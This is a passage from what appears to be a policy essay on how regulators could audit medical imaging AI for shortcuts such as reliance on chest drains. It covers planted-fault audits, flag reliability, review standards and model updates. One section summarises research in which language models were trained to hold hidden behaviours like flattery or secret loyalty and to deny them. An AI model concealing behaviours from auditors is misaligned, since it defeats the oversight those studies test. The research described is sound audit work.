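| Duty to rule out shortcuts | A list of suspected shortcuts and a test result for each | The agency, which can add to the list | The model relies on a listed shortcut, or the company omitted an obvious one |
| Voluntary evidence | Any analysis that follows published standards | The agency | The company earns no credit and goes through ordinary testing |

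If every company had to submit a mechanistic explanation, an unsafe model could still be cleared. For example, a company could accurately explain that its pneumothorax model detects chest drains, which are used to treat the condition. The explanation would pass, but the model would still miss untreated patients. The regulator would therefore need a second rule about which mechanisms are acceptable, and that rule would provide most of the protection for patients.

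A requirement triggered by a device's autonomy could use the framework in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how serious its errors would be. Software that sends patients home without a clinician's review would rank high on both. But Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each part of the framework would bring or how the framework relates to the three existing device classes.

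A gap in the test data could be the trigger instead. Suppose the agency wants to know a detector's sensitivity in patients without drains to within 10 percentage points either way. If the true figure is about 80%, the company needs roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

undrained patients with a collapsed lung. A company with only 20 could find 42 more or submit mechanistic evidence, and most would probably look for the patients. Companies could also avoid this trigger by never checking for drains, so the agency would have to name the confounders for each type of device.

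The duty to rule out shortcuts lets a company choose its method, as EASA's draft objectives do for aviation. The company could compare groups of patients, edit images or disable internal features, whichever gave the clearest result. It would have to set the pass mark before testing. For example, the AUC for patients without chest drains might have to be within 0.05 of the AUC for patients with drains and lung collapses of similar size.

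The weak point of this rule is the list, because a company has little reason to think hard about what might be wrong with its own product. The agency could keep a shared list for each type of device and add to it whenever someone discovered a new shortcut. There is a precedent for taking such decisions away from manufacturers. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Reads Medical Images* (2020), the radiologists David Larson and Curtis Langlotz proposed that the medical community, not companies, should define the diagnostic tasks that algorithms perform.

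If mechanistic evidence is voluntary, companies need a worthwhile reward for submitting it, but one that does no harm if the evidence is wrong. The FDA's discussion paper mentions several kinds of monitoring after sale, including repeated benchmark tests and reviews of sample cases by independent clinicians. A regulator might let a company with good evidence about shortcuts repeat its benchmarks once a year instead of every three months. Letting the company skip the test on undrained patients would be unwise, since that test would expose a mistake in the mechanistic analysis.

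### How to test an audit

When an auditor reports no shortcut, either the model is sound or the auditor missed something. An examiner can find out how often each happens by planting shortcuts. For pneumothorax, the examiner would train some models on X-rays in which drains usually accompany collapsed lungs and others on X-rays in which the two are unrelated. The examiner would use edited images to confirm which models rely on drains, then give all the models to auditors without saying which are which. The results would give a detection rate (the share of faulty models flagged) and a false-alarm rate (the share of sound models flagged).

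In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a network that classifies photographs. For example, a small smiley-face patch made it output "bullfrog", and a fork anywhere in the picture could make it output "cicada". Nine tools generated pictures meant to reveal the trigger for each fault. For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked reliably when the trigger was a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin.

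Newer methods did better in a follow-up contest. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of five entries identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of the two was Nicolson's TextCAVs, the concept test that needs only a written phrase. But both entries used methods that can compare the faulty network with a sound one, and a regulator examining a finished product would rarely have a sound network to compare.

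The largest exercise of this kind used language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

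Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the success of an audit depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Some tools produced useful clues that the investigator failed to use. An examiner should therefore plant shortcuts in several ways and test the auditor together with the tool.

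Neither the photograph experiments nor *AuditBench* measured false alarms, because every model they tested had a fault. *AuditBench* also did not penalise the investigator for its nine other guesses. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) included a sound model. It tested ten skin-cancer networks, trained on data in which between 0% and 90% of the melanoma photographs had an added microscope-lens artefact. The method estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activity each named concept explains, after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. At the output, the artefact's share of the importance assigned to all the named concepts rose from about 0% in the sound network to 43% in the most affected one.

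Rane and colleagues then put the sound network through a harder test, auditing it with images in which the artefact and melanoma nearly always occurred together. Their method still gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance, while a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to detect the artefact from the layer's activity) gave it up to 12%. An auditor using the probe could have blamed the model for a flaw in the audit images. Their method can't identify a shortcut missing from its list, but it reports how much variation the list leaves unexplained. A large unexplained share may mean that a shortcut is missing, or only that the network represents a listed concept in a complicated way.

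A regulator's exam would need many models to measure detection rates precisely. If auditors found 30 of 50 planted shortcuts, the detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Good results on planted shortcuts also might not carry over to real products. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* warns that networks learn planted faults unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. Examiners could reduce this problem by including models with shortcuts that nobody planted, such as the chest X-ray network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied.

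### What a flag would be worth

Suppose 100 companies submit products and 10 of the models have a serious shortcut. An audit detects 60% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. It catches 6 faulty models and flags 18 of the 90 sound ones, so only 6 of its 24 flags (25%) are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

where π is the share of submissions with a serious shortcut, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. The table shows what happens when these numbers change. Half-models are averages over many such groups of 100.

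| Faulty models per 100 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right | Unflagged models that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 6 of 24 (25%) | 4 of 76 (5%) |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 9 of 27 (33%) | 1 of 73 (1%) |
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 6 of 10.5 (57%) | 4 of 89.5 (4%) |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 of 13.5 (67%) | 1 of 86.5 (1%) |
| 30 | 60% | 20% | 18 of 32 (56%) | 12 of 68 (18%) |

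Because most submissions are sound, reducing false alarms from 20% to 5% improves the reliability of flags much more than raising detection from 60% to 90%. Auditing a riskier group also makes flags more reliable, which favours a triggered rule, but makes a clean result less reassuring. In the last row, 18% of the models that pass the audit still have a serious shortcut.

With the original numbers, a regulator that refused every flagged model would keep 18 sound ones off the market to stop 6 faulty ones. It would do better to require a further test of flagged models, such as a trial on undrained patients. Suppose 90% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones would fail that test, and its errors are independent of the audit's. Of the 24 flagged models, about 5.4 faulty ones and 0.9 sound ones would fail, so about 86% of refusals would be correct. Only 24 companies would have to run the test, instead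 of 100. The 4 faulty models that the audit missed would still reach the market.

### Standards for reviewing the evidence

Reviewers would also need a way to judge a particular submission. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a 2026 proposal mostly from researchers at the company Martian, opens with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. A regulator who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no warning that its conclusions were only partly right.

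Under the proposal, researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a shared platform, where others could add to them at any time. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines that experts would keep revising. Software would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it and issue a warning if one of them turned out to be false. A regulator could use such a system to find every clearance that relied on a discredited method.

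The draft guidelines include four criteria for a circuit. The circuit should be faithful to the model within a margin fixed in advance. Changes inside the circuit, but not outside it, should reproduce the effect. The circuit should contain no unnecessary parts, and the explanation should also hold for other kinds of data. Other guidelines call for the random-weights check that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps, and for training a sparse autoencoder several times to see whether the same features reappear.

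*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* illustrates the process with an invented medical case. Researchers claim to have found the components that let a language model recognise heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. Auditors obtain the exact model, code and data, check that the altered descriptions are still realistic, and reproduce the main results. Then they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". A component can raise that probability by making unrelated answers less likely, without favouring "urgent" over "non-urgent". When the auditors compare the scores for those two answers directly, several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the study.

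This mistake could not happen in a pneumothorax model with a single output, because the score and the probability always rise together. But a bad choice of comparison images could mislead its reviewers just as easily.

The proposal is far from ready for a regulator to enforce. It depends on volunteers its supporters have not yet recruited, and it does not settle who would govern the guidelines. It also includes a warning that passing a checklist does not prove a study right. Guidelines that change constantly would suit researchers better than companies, which need to know the rules before they begin a study. An agency could solve this by recognising dated editions, as the FDA already does with technical standards.

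Some researchers have written narrower protocols for one type of image. *endoExplain* (2026), which covers classifiers of colonoscopy images, treats a high score, a heat map that falls on the lesion and a response to altered images as three separate observations, and records how they relate. The protocol exposed a confounder linked to the source of the images, which sharply limited what anyone could claim about the classifiers. A regulator could ask for such a record without accepting the heat maps as proof.

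### Access and trade secrets

An audit doesn't have to make a company's trade secrets public. Companies already give the FDA confidential information. An auditor could also work on the company's own computers, choosing the images and silencing features without taking a copy of the model. Rane and colleagues' method needs only the model's internal activity and a few hundred labelled images. The agency could publish the results that matter to hospitals, such as sensitivity in undrained patients, and keep the technical details private.

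Deciding who should do the work is harder, since companies that audit their own models can choose the most flattering analysis. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether qualified independent organisations could run parts of the evaluation and maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Larson and Langlotz similarly suggested in 2020 that companies submit their algorithms to an independent body, which would run them all on a common set of images. Such a body could keep some images with planted confounders secret so that companies could not prepare for them. It would be more independent if the agency assigned it to each case, since an auditor that companies choose and pay has a reason to be lenient.

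A company that builds on another developer's foundation model may not have access to the model's weights. The voluntary file that the FDA has suggested might not provide that access. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists subgroup performance and safety guardrails among the file's possible contents, but not weights or internal activity. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

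A strict mechanistic requirement could make a small device maker responsible for evidence that only the much larger company supplying its model can produce. The supplier could run the experiments itself or give auditors supervised access, but a voluntary scheme would not oblige it to do either. Device makers might respond by switching to models with downloadable weights. A duty to rule out shortcuts by any valid method would be easier to meet, because a device maker could do this without access to the model's internals.

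### Older products and later updates

The older products that serve as predicates in 510(k) reviews supplied no mechanistic evidence. If a new pneumothorax detector relied on chest drains, its maker could reply that the predicate probably does too. The FDA could avoid this argument by writing an absolute standard for the device type into the special controls, such as a minimum sensitivity in undrained patients. Older products would still have an advantage if only new ones had to meet the standard. A regulator could give makers of older products a few years to comply, or apply the standard when they next make a significant change to the product.

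Evidence that was accurate at clearance can become wrong when a model is updated, and many companies want to retrain their models as new data arrive. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they may have. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the agency reviews the plan with the original submission, so the company need not file again for each change the plan covers. Covington notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

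Retraining changes the weights. A feature that responded to drains may split, weaken or move to another part of the network, and an autoencoder trained on the old version may describe the new one badly. The reliance on drains can also grow while the usual test score improves. Suppose 80% of the test patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. Before an update, the model's AUC is 0.93 for these patients and 0.80 for those without a drain, each measured against the same patients without a collapse. After the update, the figures are 0.97 and 0.70. The overall AUC rises:

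before: 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.904

after: 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.916

A plan that required only a stable or improved overall AUC would let the company release this update, even though the model has become worse for the patients in most danger.

The plan could require the company to repeat its shortcut tests after each retraining and withhold the update if any result fell outside limits set at clearance. Comparing patients with and without drains takes little work once someone has labelled the images. Repeating a mechanistic audit takes more work, because investigators may have to train a new autoencoder, label its features again and redo the silencing experiments. A company that updates its model every month might therefore update less often, which would delay real improvements as well as harmful changes. A regulator could reduce this work by requiring the full audit only when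 a quicker test detected a change.

This remedy assumes the device maker knows when its model has changed. The developer of a foundation model may update it without the device maker's involvement. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. A contract could fix the version the device uses and require notice before any change, which would give the device maker time to repeat its tests. Hall Render adds that generative products can change in ways that are hard to specify in advance, including through new prompts or new sources of retrieved information. Such a change could alter how the product uses an image without changing the weights, so an audit of the weights alone would miss it.
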